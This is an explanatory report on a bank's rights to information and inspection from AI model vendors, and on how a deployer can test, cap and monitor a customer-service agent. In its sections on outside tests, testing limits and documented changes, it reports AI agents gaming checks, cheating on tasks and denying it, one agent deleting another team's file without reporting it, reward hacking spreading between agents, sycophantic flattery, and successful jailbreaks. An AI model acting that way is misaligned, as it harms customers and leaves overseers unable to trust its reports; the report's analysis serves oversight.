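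The Act has much stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit. Deployers of such systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. In return, they are entitled to instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it and the known circumstances in which it may fail. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it will get.

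An agent that answers questions about fees is probably not high-risk, but a model that helped the bank decide who gets a loan probably would be. The bank was due to get these rights in August 2026, but the EU delayed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment.

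The EU's lawmakers said the delay was partly due to late technical standards, and argued that the original timetable was too heavy a burden on companies. The delay may be fair to suppliers, but it means that for sixteen more months, a deployer such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring system will have no right under the Act to know how accurate the system is.

### California, New York and federal law

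American laws on frontier AI give customers less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and follow them. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a framework to explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk. Developers must also publish a report on their models' abilities, intended uses, risk assessments and outside evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

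The bank can read these documents, like anyone else, but they largely cover the same ground as the system cards. Developers give more sensitive information to the California Office of Emergency Services, including confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally and reports of critical safety incidents. According to a California Legislature digest, the state's public-records law does not apply to these filings. The bank would have no right to see a report of a serious incident, even if it used the model concerned.

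Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the bank could not enforce the law itself. Lawmakers also softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty, exempted false statements that a developer reasonably made in good faith, and narrowed the definition of some reportable incidents to require actual harm, among other changes. The narrower definition matters to deployers who want regulators to hear about near misses.

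New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after changes that, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), brought it close to California's law. A summary by the law firm Davis Polk says developers must file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. The Act gives customers no separate entitlement to information either.

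RAISE could eventually help banks because of who will enforce it. The New York Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It will therefore receive reports from developers and oversee some of the banks that rely on their models, and it might use what it learns from the developers to ask the banks better questions. That would improve supervision of the banks but would not give them the developers' filings.

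Cooley found no federal law of this kind in its March 2026 review. President Trump had instead ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports.

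The Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a federal law, lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it does not give banks the right to inspect those companies. The regulators' guidance on models is addressed to banks and does not require developers to disclose anything.

### The right to inspect a bank's suppliers

A deployer comes closest to a true inspection right under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, DORA has regulated the contracts that banks, insurers and most other financial firms have with technology suppliers. It defines technology services broadly, as ongoing digital and data services, so it almost certainly covers a model that a bank uses through an interface.

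Article 30 of DORA requires each of these contracts to describe the service, name the places where the supplier will process data, and commit the supplier to help when something goes wrong. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", including the right to take copies of relevant documents.

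The bank is responsible for including these terms, and a supervisor can penalise it for signing without them. This strengthens the bank's negotiating position, because it can truthfully tell a vendor that the law requires them. A vendor that wants European banks to use its model for important work has to offer inspection terms even to customers whose demands it could otherwise ignore.

The Dublin subsidiary may not be able to use this right, however. A function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that answers questions about fees might not qualify if customers can also ring a call centre. The bank makes this assessment itself, subject to its supervisor's oversight. Classifying the agent as critical or important gives the bank a right to inspect the vendor but also adds to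 its own obligations, including a plan for leaving the vendor without disrupting service.

It is also unclear how much of a model an inspection would cover. DORA is about whether financial firms can withstand and recover from technical failures such as outages, cyberattacks and lost data. A bank could reasonably ask to see how the vendor tests whether hidden instructions can hijack the model, because that is a security problem. It would find it harder to argue that the right covers the training data or the tests for hallucination. The word "unrestricted" favours the bank, but the article gives it a right to monitor the supplier's performance of a service, which is quite different from a right to study how the supplier made its product.

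#### How cloud companies handled inspection

Cloud companies faced this problem before AI developers did. Financial regulators had required similar contract terms for outsourcing, and a company with thousands of financial customers could not let each of them send a team to its data centres. An inspection by one customer might also expose another's data. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers.

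In 2024 the Commission adopted detailed rules on these alternatives. A bank may join other customers in a pooled audit, or use certificates and audit reports from the supplier. For critical or important functions, it has to check that the certificates cover the systems it depends on, keep its contractual right to carry out its own audit, and avoid relying on certificates alone over time. A SOC 2 report could therefore replace some of the bank's visits to a supplier.

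The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group runs the best-known pooled audits. European financial firms formed it in 2017 on the initiative of Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator. Its members agree on what to examine, send a joint team of their own auditors and share the findings, so each member gets a much deeper examination than it could carry out alone. The group has audited Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

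Banks could also audit a model developer jointly. The cloud audits are evidence that competitors can cooperate and that large suppliers will allow joint audits. But those audits examine security controls and recovery plans, for which auditors have established standards. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether a frontier model is reliable enough to answer bank customers, so a joint team would first have to agree on what to look for.

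A bank's choice of vendor affects what it can inspect. If the bank buys a model through a cloud company that hosts the model, its contract and audit rights are with the cloud company. That may be convenient, because the large cloud companies already offer terms designed for DORA. But the auditors would find a copy of the weights and the systems that run the model, while the developer would still hold the training data, test logs and incident reports.

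European financial supervisors have a separate power to oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the whole sector. They can inspect these companies and penalise them up to 1 per cent of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day they fail to cooperate. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

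Organisations outside finance have a narrower right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. When a vendor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, the contract must let the customer audit how the vendor handles that data. A hospital could use this right to check who can read its patients' messages, but not to find out how often the model gives bad medical advice.

### Vendors' standard terms

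Most deployers get any other rights from the vendor's standard contract. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published very similar business terms in 2025. All three promised not to train their models on business customers' content by default. They also agreed to defend customers against certain copyright claims over the models' output, with exceptions for customers who had caused the problem.

For most other losses, each company limited its liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the bank pays a penny for each of the million messages its agent handles in a year, the most it could recover is £10,000. Two hundred mistaken refunds of £50 would reach that limit. The bank would also have to show that the vendor had broken the contract, which would be difficult because the vendors did not promise that their models would answer correctly.

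A contract can entitle the bank to documents. Data-protection terms often treat the vendor's security audit reports as the normal way to satisfy an audit request. But none of the three sets of standard terms gave customers a right to inspect a model, and all of them prohibited reverse engineering.

Under the terms, customers could test a model by sending it questions and checking the answers. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies restricted customers from circumventing safeguards without approval, and Google's cloud terms attached conditions to publishing benchmark results. The bank has good reasons to test whether a customer could trick its agent into giving a refund, but it should get written permission before making a serious attempt.

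Vendors also promised some notice before withdrawing a model. Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days. Google's cloud terms promised twelve months before discontinuing a whole service, which is not the same as retiring one model within it. OpenAI announced retirement dates publicly, with varying notice. Two months is a short time for the bank to test a replacement on its old messages, rewrite the agent's instructions and get the result approved internally.

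Standard terms also usually let the vendor change the contract after giving notice, and a customer that objects can do little except leave. A bank that wants fixed terms has to negotiate its own agreement.

### Bargaining power

An international bank that buys access for 100,000 employees might be able to negotiate with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but a bank that pays £10,000 a year has no realistic prospect of doing so. These contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the largest customers have obtained. Those customers can reasonably ask for terms that the standard contracts lack, including a higher limit on liability, longer notice before the vendor retires a model, prompt warning of incidents that affect the model, and a confidential briefing on its test results. Each of these would burden the vendor, but none would require it to disclose its trade secrets.

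Even a very large customer would probably not get access to the weights or the full training data. METR, a specialist evaluator, tested Mythos 5.2 through an interface, and a bank can hardly expect more access than that.

Small deployers can partly make up for their weak bargaining position by buying through a cloud company whose standard terms already reflect years of demands from large banks and their regulators. They can also work together, as the GovAI Coalition's members did to write the AI FactSheet. Threatening to switch suppliers is less effective, because the main alternatives offer similar terms.

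Legal rights matter most to small deployers, because the information that Article 53 guarantees and the Code's 14-day limit for answering questions do not depend on how much a downstream provider spends. A three-person company has the same entitlement as an international bank, although the bank is more likely to have a lawyer who knows about it.

### What the bank could demand

The table shows how these rules apply to the Dublin subsidiary, assuming it built its agent on a model whose developer has signed the Code of Practice.

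| What the bank wants | Can it demand it? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's intended uses and the types and sources of its training data | Yes, by law | The description is short, and the bank must count as a downstream provider |
| Answers to questions about the model's limitations | Yes, by law | The bank must need the answer, and the developer may protect trade secrets |
| Evidence of how the vendor protects customers' messages | Yes, by law and contract | The vendor will usually offer an audit report first |
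| Inspection of the vendor's security and recovery plans | Yes, if the agent supports a critical or important function | The bank may have to accept a pooled audit |
| Notice before the model retires | By contract | The period may be short |
| A higher liability limit, warning of incidents or a briefing on test results | Only if the vendor agrees | The bank probably spends too little to insist |
| The subjects covered by the training data, or the computing power used | No | The AI Office can request both |
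| The developer's full test logs and internal incident reports | No | Regulators can obtain some of them |
| The model's weights | No | The Commission can demand access |
| The reason for a particular reply | No | The developer may not know it either |

The bank should ask its questions before it signs. Article 53 covers firms that intend to build on a model, so the bank doesn't have to be a customer yet, and a vendor still hoping to make the sale has more reason to answer fully. The bank can then try to have the most important answers written into the contract. If the vendor refuses, the bank can set a lower cap on refunds or choose another model. Switching would be much harder once the bank relied on this one for a million messages a year.

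## The case that a deployer's own testing and controls are enough

A bank whose vendor won't answer its questions can still test its agent and limit what the agent may do. Some people think that is enough. They argue that the harm a model can do depends on the job an organisation gives it. One company might use a model to write birthday messages while another uses the same model to issue refunds. The bank knows its own fees, customers and legal duties better than any developer or auditor, so it is best placed to judge whether the agent does its job.

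On this view, the bank needs to know roughly how often the agent fails at this particular job and to make sure it can withstand those failures, but it doesn't need to know why they happen. It can estimate the failure rate by testing the agent, and limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. The bank's own test results, unlike a system card, don't depend on the developer's honesty, so they partly meet the demand for independent knowledge.

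Employers already rely on checks and controls to manage people whose minds they cannot inspect. A bank checks a new cashier's references, supervises the first few weeks, limits the cash in the till and keeps records. The comparison is imperfect because cashiers make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of an AI agent has the same faults. One fault can therefore affect thousands of customers before anyone complains.

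### How banks validate models they cannot see

For decades, banks have used models whose formulas other companies keep secret, for example to score borrowers and detect fraud. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on such models, known as SR 11-7. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together.

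SR 11-7 accepted that a vendor might keep its code secret. It expected a bank to ask for evidence of how the vendor had designed and tested the product, and then to validate the bank's own use of it. A bank that could not see the code would rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs changed, and on comparing the product with other models. It would also monitor the results on its own customers and plan for the vendor ending support for the product.

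A bank can test a credit score without knowing its formula. It can sort last year's borrowers into bands by score and count how many in each band failed to repay. If the borrowers with the best scores defaulted more often than those in the band below, something is wrong with the score. Regulators call this outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with what later happened.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the same principle. The new guidance acknowledges that banks "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology" but still calls validating vendor products an important part of managing risk. Banks should monitor these products and use outcomes analysis to check that they remain accurate and fit for purpose. The people who validate a model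 should have enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

This is a good precedent for governing a model without its code, but a weaker one for relying on tests alone, because SR 26-2 also describes understanding a vendor model's design and data as sound practice. Frontier developers disclose very little about their data.

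A credit-scoring model is also much easier to check than an agent. It produces one number, which the bank can later compare with whether the borrower repaid. If an agent tells a customer the wrong overdraft fee, the customer may never notice, so the bank has to pay someone to check.

### Why the guidance leaves out AI agents

SR 26-2 does not cover the bank's agent, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, though, a bank's existing risk management should guide how it controls such systems. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

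The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. The critic in American Banker agreed that the old framework did not fit language models, but objected that regulators had removed it without replacing it. Examiners would still ask how a bank tested and monitored its agents, and the bank would have to work out the answer itself. A second American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology was moving too quickly for a fixed framework, and that banks should not read the exclusion as permission to do nothing.

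The regulators promised a formal request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They apparently haven't issued it, so there are no public answers from banks to compare. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) did not include it as of 2 December.

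The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that regulators were privately questioning banks, in writing and in conversation, to understand how they used AI, but were not yet telling them what to do. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that the OCC had already observed in the spring that the industry's methods for validating advanced AI were still evolving.

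In September a group representing state regulators, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

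In November the OCC (2026) published its own framework for examiners, which covers AI agents in customer service. The framework suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

That closely matches the argument for relying on a deployer's own controls. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no duties for banks. The framework also leaves banks to adapt validation to models that give varying answers and change often. American regulators therefore broadly accept the reasoning but have not settled what an agent must do to pass.

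### What outside tests can find

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies a check without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

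The table gives results for seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
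| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

These differences are large enough to affect which model a bank buys. Suppose 10,000 of the agent's million messages give it a chance to take a shortcut, such as marking a complaint as resolved when it isn't. At the lowest rate in the table, the agent would take the shortcut 80 times a year, and at the highest, 6,280 times. The highest rate among the three Google models is almost eight times the lowest, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate.

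The bank should not expect exactly these rates, because its work differs from Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes it hard for a buyer to judge how relevant they are. The tracker can help the bank choose which models to test, but the bank still has to test them.

Checking what an agent did is more reliable than asking it whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

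Models also occasionally make mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a group of four questions, with four tries at each. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and one of the weaker models scored 19 per cent.

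The consistency measure is strict. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six, an accuracy of 83 per cent. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and only five of them leave out the mistake, so the model scores one-third on that question.

The results also show that mistakes cluster. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 96 to 98 per cent of the time would get all 16 attempts right in only 52 to 72 per cent of groups. The real average was well above that, so some questions must cause a disproportionate share of the errors. The bank can therefore find the kinds of message its agent handles badly and send them to staff. But if its tests omit those messages, the agent will look more reliable than it is.

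A text-only agent would probably do better than these figures suggest. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. A bank that buys a cheap model should be more worried, since the gap between what a model could do and what it did reliably was much wider for some models than for others.

### A testing programme for the bank's agent

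The bank could start by drawing 3,000 of last year's messages at random, removing personal details and having experienced staff record the right answer to each. The sample has to be random for the bank to estimate how often the agent will fail. The bank should also build a second set of hard cases, such as disputed refunds, fees that changed during the year and attempts to trick the agent, and report those results separately.

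The staff who write the agent's instructions should not see the test messages, because they could adjust the instructions until the agent passed. Some messages should date from after the latest fee change, to show whether the agent handles the new fees.

The bank then runs these messages through the whole system, with the instructions, account connections and settings that customers will get. Kelly and colleagues gave models no standing instructions or tools because they wanted to measure the models alone. The bank needs to measure the whole system, because a good model with an out-of-date price list will still misquote fees. It should run each message several times and reword some of them to check whether the agent treats similar customers alike.

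Before looking at any results, the bank has to decide what counts as a failure. A wrong fee surely does, and so does a refund to someone who isn't eligible, but staff may disagree about a correct reply that leaves out a useful warning. They should also grade failures by severity, so that a clumsy sentence counts less than disclosing another customer's balance.

Another AI model can do much of the scoring. Kelly and colleagues used one as a judge, and when a different model rechecked the answers the judge had marked wrong, it flagged only 3 per cent as possibly right. The answers marked right were not rechecked, and a bank most needs to find any errors among those. Staff should therefore score a random sample of them themselves.

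If the results are good enough, the bank can move to a pilot. At first the agent might draft replies for staff to correct and send, which produces more test data at little risk to customers. Later the agent could answer a small share of customers directly. The pilot is worth doing even after thorough testing, because people may write to a machine differently from how they wrote to staff.

The bank keeps checking the agent's replies after launch, having decided in advance what would make it withdraw the agent. Suppose it can tolerate one wrong fee per thousand replies, and staff check a random 1,000 replies each month. At that rate, they would find four or more errors by chance only about once in 50 months, so four is a reasonable trigger for withdrawal. If the true rate rose to one in a hundred, staff would almost certainly find at least four errors in the first month. If it rose only to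 three in a thousand, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding that many each month.

A deployer should stop the agent the first time it makes certain errors, such as showing a customer someone else's account, because waiting for a statistical pattern would put more customers at risk.

### How much a clean test proves

If the agent passes every test, the bank can work out how high the agent's failure rate might still be, but it cannot conclude that the agent never fails.

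If the agent fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank can treat a failure rate as implausible if it would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest plausible rate, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

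The next table applies the formula to the bank's million messages a year. The last column assumes that a person takes one minute to check each reply.

| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year that remain possible | Time to check the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 500 hours |
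| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5,000 hours |

The agent could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail up to 1,000 times a year. If it failed one test, that upper bound would rise to nearly 1,600. To rule out more than ten failures a year, the bank would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. At a penny a message, the agent's replies would cost only £3,000, but checking them would take one person about three years.

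These are upper limits, so an agent that passes 3,000 tests may do much better. The limits also depend on several assumptions, and most violations of those assumptions make the limits too optimistic.

The tests have to be independent. Running 300 messages ten times each gives 3,000 results but only 300 different messages, and if the agent's mistakes cluster on particular kinds of question, the repeats reveal little about the kinds that are missing. Failures can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed AI agents in networks of 256 and found that 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The bank's agent might fail in a similar way if its copies shared notes about past cases, and a test of one copy working alone would not detect this.

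The tests also have to resemble the messages customers will send, including those from fraudsters, who keep looking for a message that works. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, participants broke through the most resistant model's safeguards in 0.3 per cent of attempts. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who learned from each failure might do better.

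The scoring must catch every failure. If it catches only 80 per cent of them, 3,000 clean results are consistent with up to 1,250 failures a year instead of 1,000. The agent must also behave with customers as it did in the test, which it may not do because vendors change their models and some models can recognise a test.

The arithmetic therefore supports relying on a deployer's own testing for common faults but not for rare ones. A bank might accept a few hundred misquoted fees a year if it corrected them. A hospital that could accept only one fatal error in a million answers would need three million tests without a fatal error, and no hospital is likely to run and check that many.

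### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Supporters of this view can reply that the bank should limit the damage from rare failures instead of trying to prove that they never happen. This requires limits that work even when the model ignores its instructions. A customer might talk the agent into ignoring an instruction not to refund more than £50, but the payment system can be set to reject any larger refund the agent attempts.

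A cap on each refund is not enough. If someone found a trick for getting £50 and shared it online, 1,000 people could use it overnight and cost the bank £50,000. A limit of £1,000 a day on the agent's total refunds would keep the loss to £1,000 for each day the bank failed to notice. Customers with valid claims would sometimes have to wait for staff, so the bank would have to weigh their inconvenience against its losses.

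Caps also reduce how much testing the bank needs. Suppose it can afford to lose £5,000 a year to mistaken refunds. With a cap of £50 per refund, that allows 100 mistakes, and the bank would need 30,000 tests without a mistake to show that the agent makes no more than that. A £5 cap would allow 1,000 mistakes and reduce the number of tests needed to 3,000.

Narrow permissions have a similar effect. An agent answering a customer should be able to open only that customer's account, and it doesn't need the ability to delete records. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents that people posted online. A classifier labelled 17 per cent of them as destructive actions and 43 per cent as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about disasters than about uneventful days,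 so they cannot show how often agents misbehave, though they are better evidence of the kinds of trouble that permissions should prevent.

Logs let the bank find the customers affected by a fault and put things right. The logs should record each message and reply, the documents the agent consulted and every action it took, and they should be stored where the agent cannot alter them. The bank could then search for every customer who had received last year's fee.

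The bank also needs a fallback for when it switches the agent off. A million messages a year is about 2,700 a day. If a person needs five minutes for each, answering them would take nearly 230 hours of work and more than 30 people each day. A bank that has dismissed those people can still switch the agent off but may be reluctant to, which weakens every other control.

These limits work best on payments and least well on what the agent tells customers, because no cap applies to a wrong statement about a mortgage. The bank can reduce this risk by using ordinary software to check any fee in a reply against the current price list before the reply is sent, but it cannot check every kind of advice this way. Caps also would not prevent the agent from refusing valid refunds to one group of customers more often than another, since every refusal would be within the limits.

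The claim that risk arises only in a particular use is also too strong. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a bank that uses it to answer questions about fees has little reason to test for that ability and could not remove it. Banks that use the same model may also fail in the same way on the same day, and none of them would discover that risk by testing its own agent. A deployer's controls protect the deployer and its customers reasonably well, but not everyone else.

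### How well human review works

Many organisations plan to have a person approve an agent's important actions. The OCC framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who reviews an action before it takes place, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the agent and can step in. Morrison Foerster notes that the choice can depend on how serious and reversible the actions are and how many there are. The bank might require approval for refunds above £50 and monitor the rest.

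Good evidence on how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes is scarce. Kelly and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they also gave some of their questions to people. On the 136 questions used in the final test, people answered correctly 91 per cent of the time, usually in about a minute. The researchers attributed all the wrong answers to human error, not unclear questions. But they had already excluded questions that fewer than three in four people got right, which inflated the figure.

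Suppose the agent proposes 20,000 larger refunds a year and 200 of them are wrong. If reviewers made mistakes as often as those volunteers did, about 18 bad refunds would get through instead of 200. But the volunteers were solving puzzles, whereas a reviewer sees an answer that is usually right and comes with a fluent explanation. People who approve dozens of correct proposals in a row tend to check the next one less carefully, so the bank should expect to miss more than 18.

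Reviewers do better when they have something to check against, such as the customer's message, the transaction and the refund policy, because they can then work out the answer independently. If they see only the agent's summary of a complaint, they can judge little more than whether it sounds reasonable. Checking the originals takes longer, however. At three minutes each, 20,000 approvals a year would take 1,000 hours.

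The bank can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by slipping known ones into their queue, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images. If the reviewers caught all of the first 100, the same 3/*n* calculation would put their miss rate below about 3 per cent for mistakes of that kind.

Catching a mistake may not prevent the next one either. In Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. If the bank's agent can look up earlier cases, staff who reject a bad refund should also remove it from the records the agent learns from.

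### How many deployers test

Many organisations apparently lack the testing and controls this case depends on. American Banker cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 per cent had a mature way of governing them. What counts as "mature" is a matter of judgement, and Deloitte has an interest in the result because it sells advice on the subject. Still, the result is consistent with the survey evidence of unapproved agents, because organisations can't have tested agents they didn't know about.

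Neither figure measures how many companies test their agents before using them, or how many run enough tests to detect a fault that occurs once in a thousand messages. According to American Banker, most financial institutions have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a policy against using others, none of which is evidence that an agent works. As a simpler check on whether a bank is in control, the article suggests asking whether it could name the person responsible for each of its important agents without making a phone call.

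## Whether the system tested is the system in use

The bank's test results only apply to the agent customers use if the vendor keeps supplying the same system and the model behaves with customers as it did in the tests. Either condition can fail even if the bank changes nothing.

### What a fixed version name covers

Vendors often sell a model under both a general name, such as gpt-4.1, and a dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The dated name refers to a single version, but the vendor can switch the general name to a newer version overnight. A deployer that has validated a version should therefore use its dated name.

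Some models have no dated name, and Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies they scored in 2025 had published no policy on numbering and retiring versions: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. These six companies' public change logs are less help than a policy would be to a customer who needs to plan ahead.

A vendor can keep a model's name, even a dated one, while changing anything that affects its replies. That includes the model's weights, any hidden instructions the vendor adds, safety filters, default settings such as how long the model reasons, and the software and chips that run it.

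Small differences in how a vendor runs a model can change its answers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Changing only the number of requests processed together altered the model's top choice of next word, or part of a word, on 1 per cent of prompts, mostly those where its top two choices were almost tied. Most such changes are probably harmless, but the bank would care if the near-tie was between granting a refund and refusing it.

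OpenAI used to attach a code to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by repeatedly sending the same prompt with the same settings. The dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 8.4 per cent of replies. OpenAI has never explained exactly what the codes reflect, so a new code does not necessarily mean new behaviour. But the bank could not have used them to confirm that it was still calling the system it had tested. OpenAI has left the codes out of its newer interface.

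Vendors eventually retire the version that was tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four models in September 2025 and tried to repeat the tests a year later. Google and Mistral had retired their models, a hosting company had withdrawn the type of access used to test DeepSeek's, and only OpenAI's was still available under the same name.

A vendor can also route requests for one model to another. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the switch, but a deployer that missed the notice would have kept requesting 3.7 Flash and getting 3.8 Flash. Facchini found that contracts gave customers between zero and six months' notice. In both cases that could be checked, the vendor gave less notice than it had promised.

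A replacement model needs new tests even if it is better. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tested several generations of Claude on programming tasks and found that some newer models returned errors or wrapped their output in extra data. The trial was small and manual, but the bank could face a similar problem. If its payment system accepts refund instructions only in a fixed format, a more capable model that adds a line of explanation could stop refunds.

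### Documented changes

Three accounts by developers describe changes that made their products worse: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), the last of which concerns Anthropic's programming tool.

| Dates | Product | What changed | Effect |
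|---|---|---|---|
| 24–29 April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | An update to the model's training | The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts |
| From 5 August 2025 into September | Claude Sonnet 4 | A fault sent some requests to servers set up for longer texts | Worse replies; 16 per cent of requests affected in the worst hour |
| 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | An error in server settings | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious mistakes in code |
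| 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Claude Code | A lower default level of reasoning | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Claude Code and related products | A fault repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetful and repetitive replies |
| 16–20 April 2026 | Claude Code and related products | A hidden instruction to keep replies short | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

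The developers' own tests missed most of these problems. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

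Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to keep replies short and found no problem. In 2025, it did not start investigating complaints until late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared, because early reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Companies tend to publish accounts like these after customers complain, so the table probably leaves out many smaller changes.

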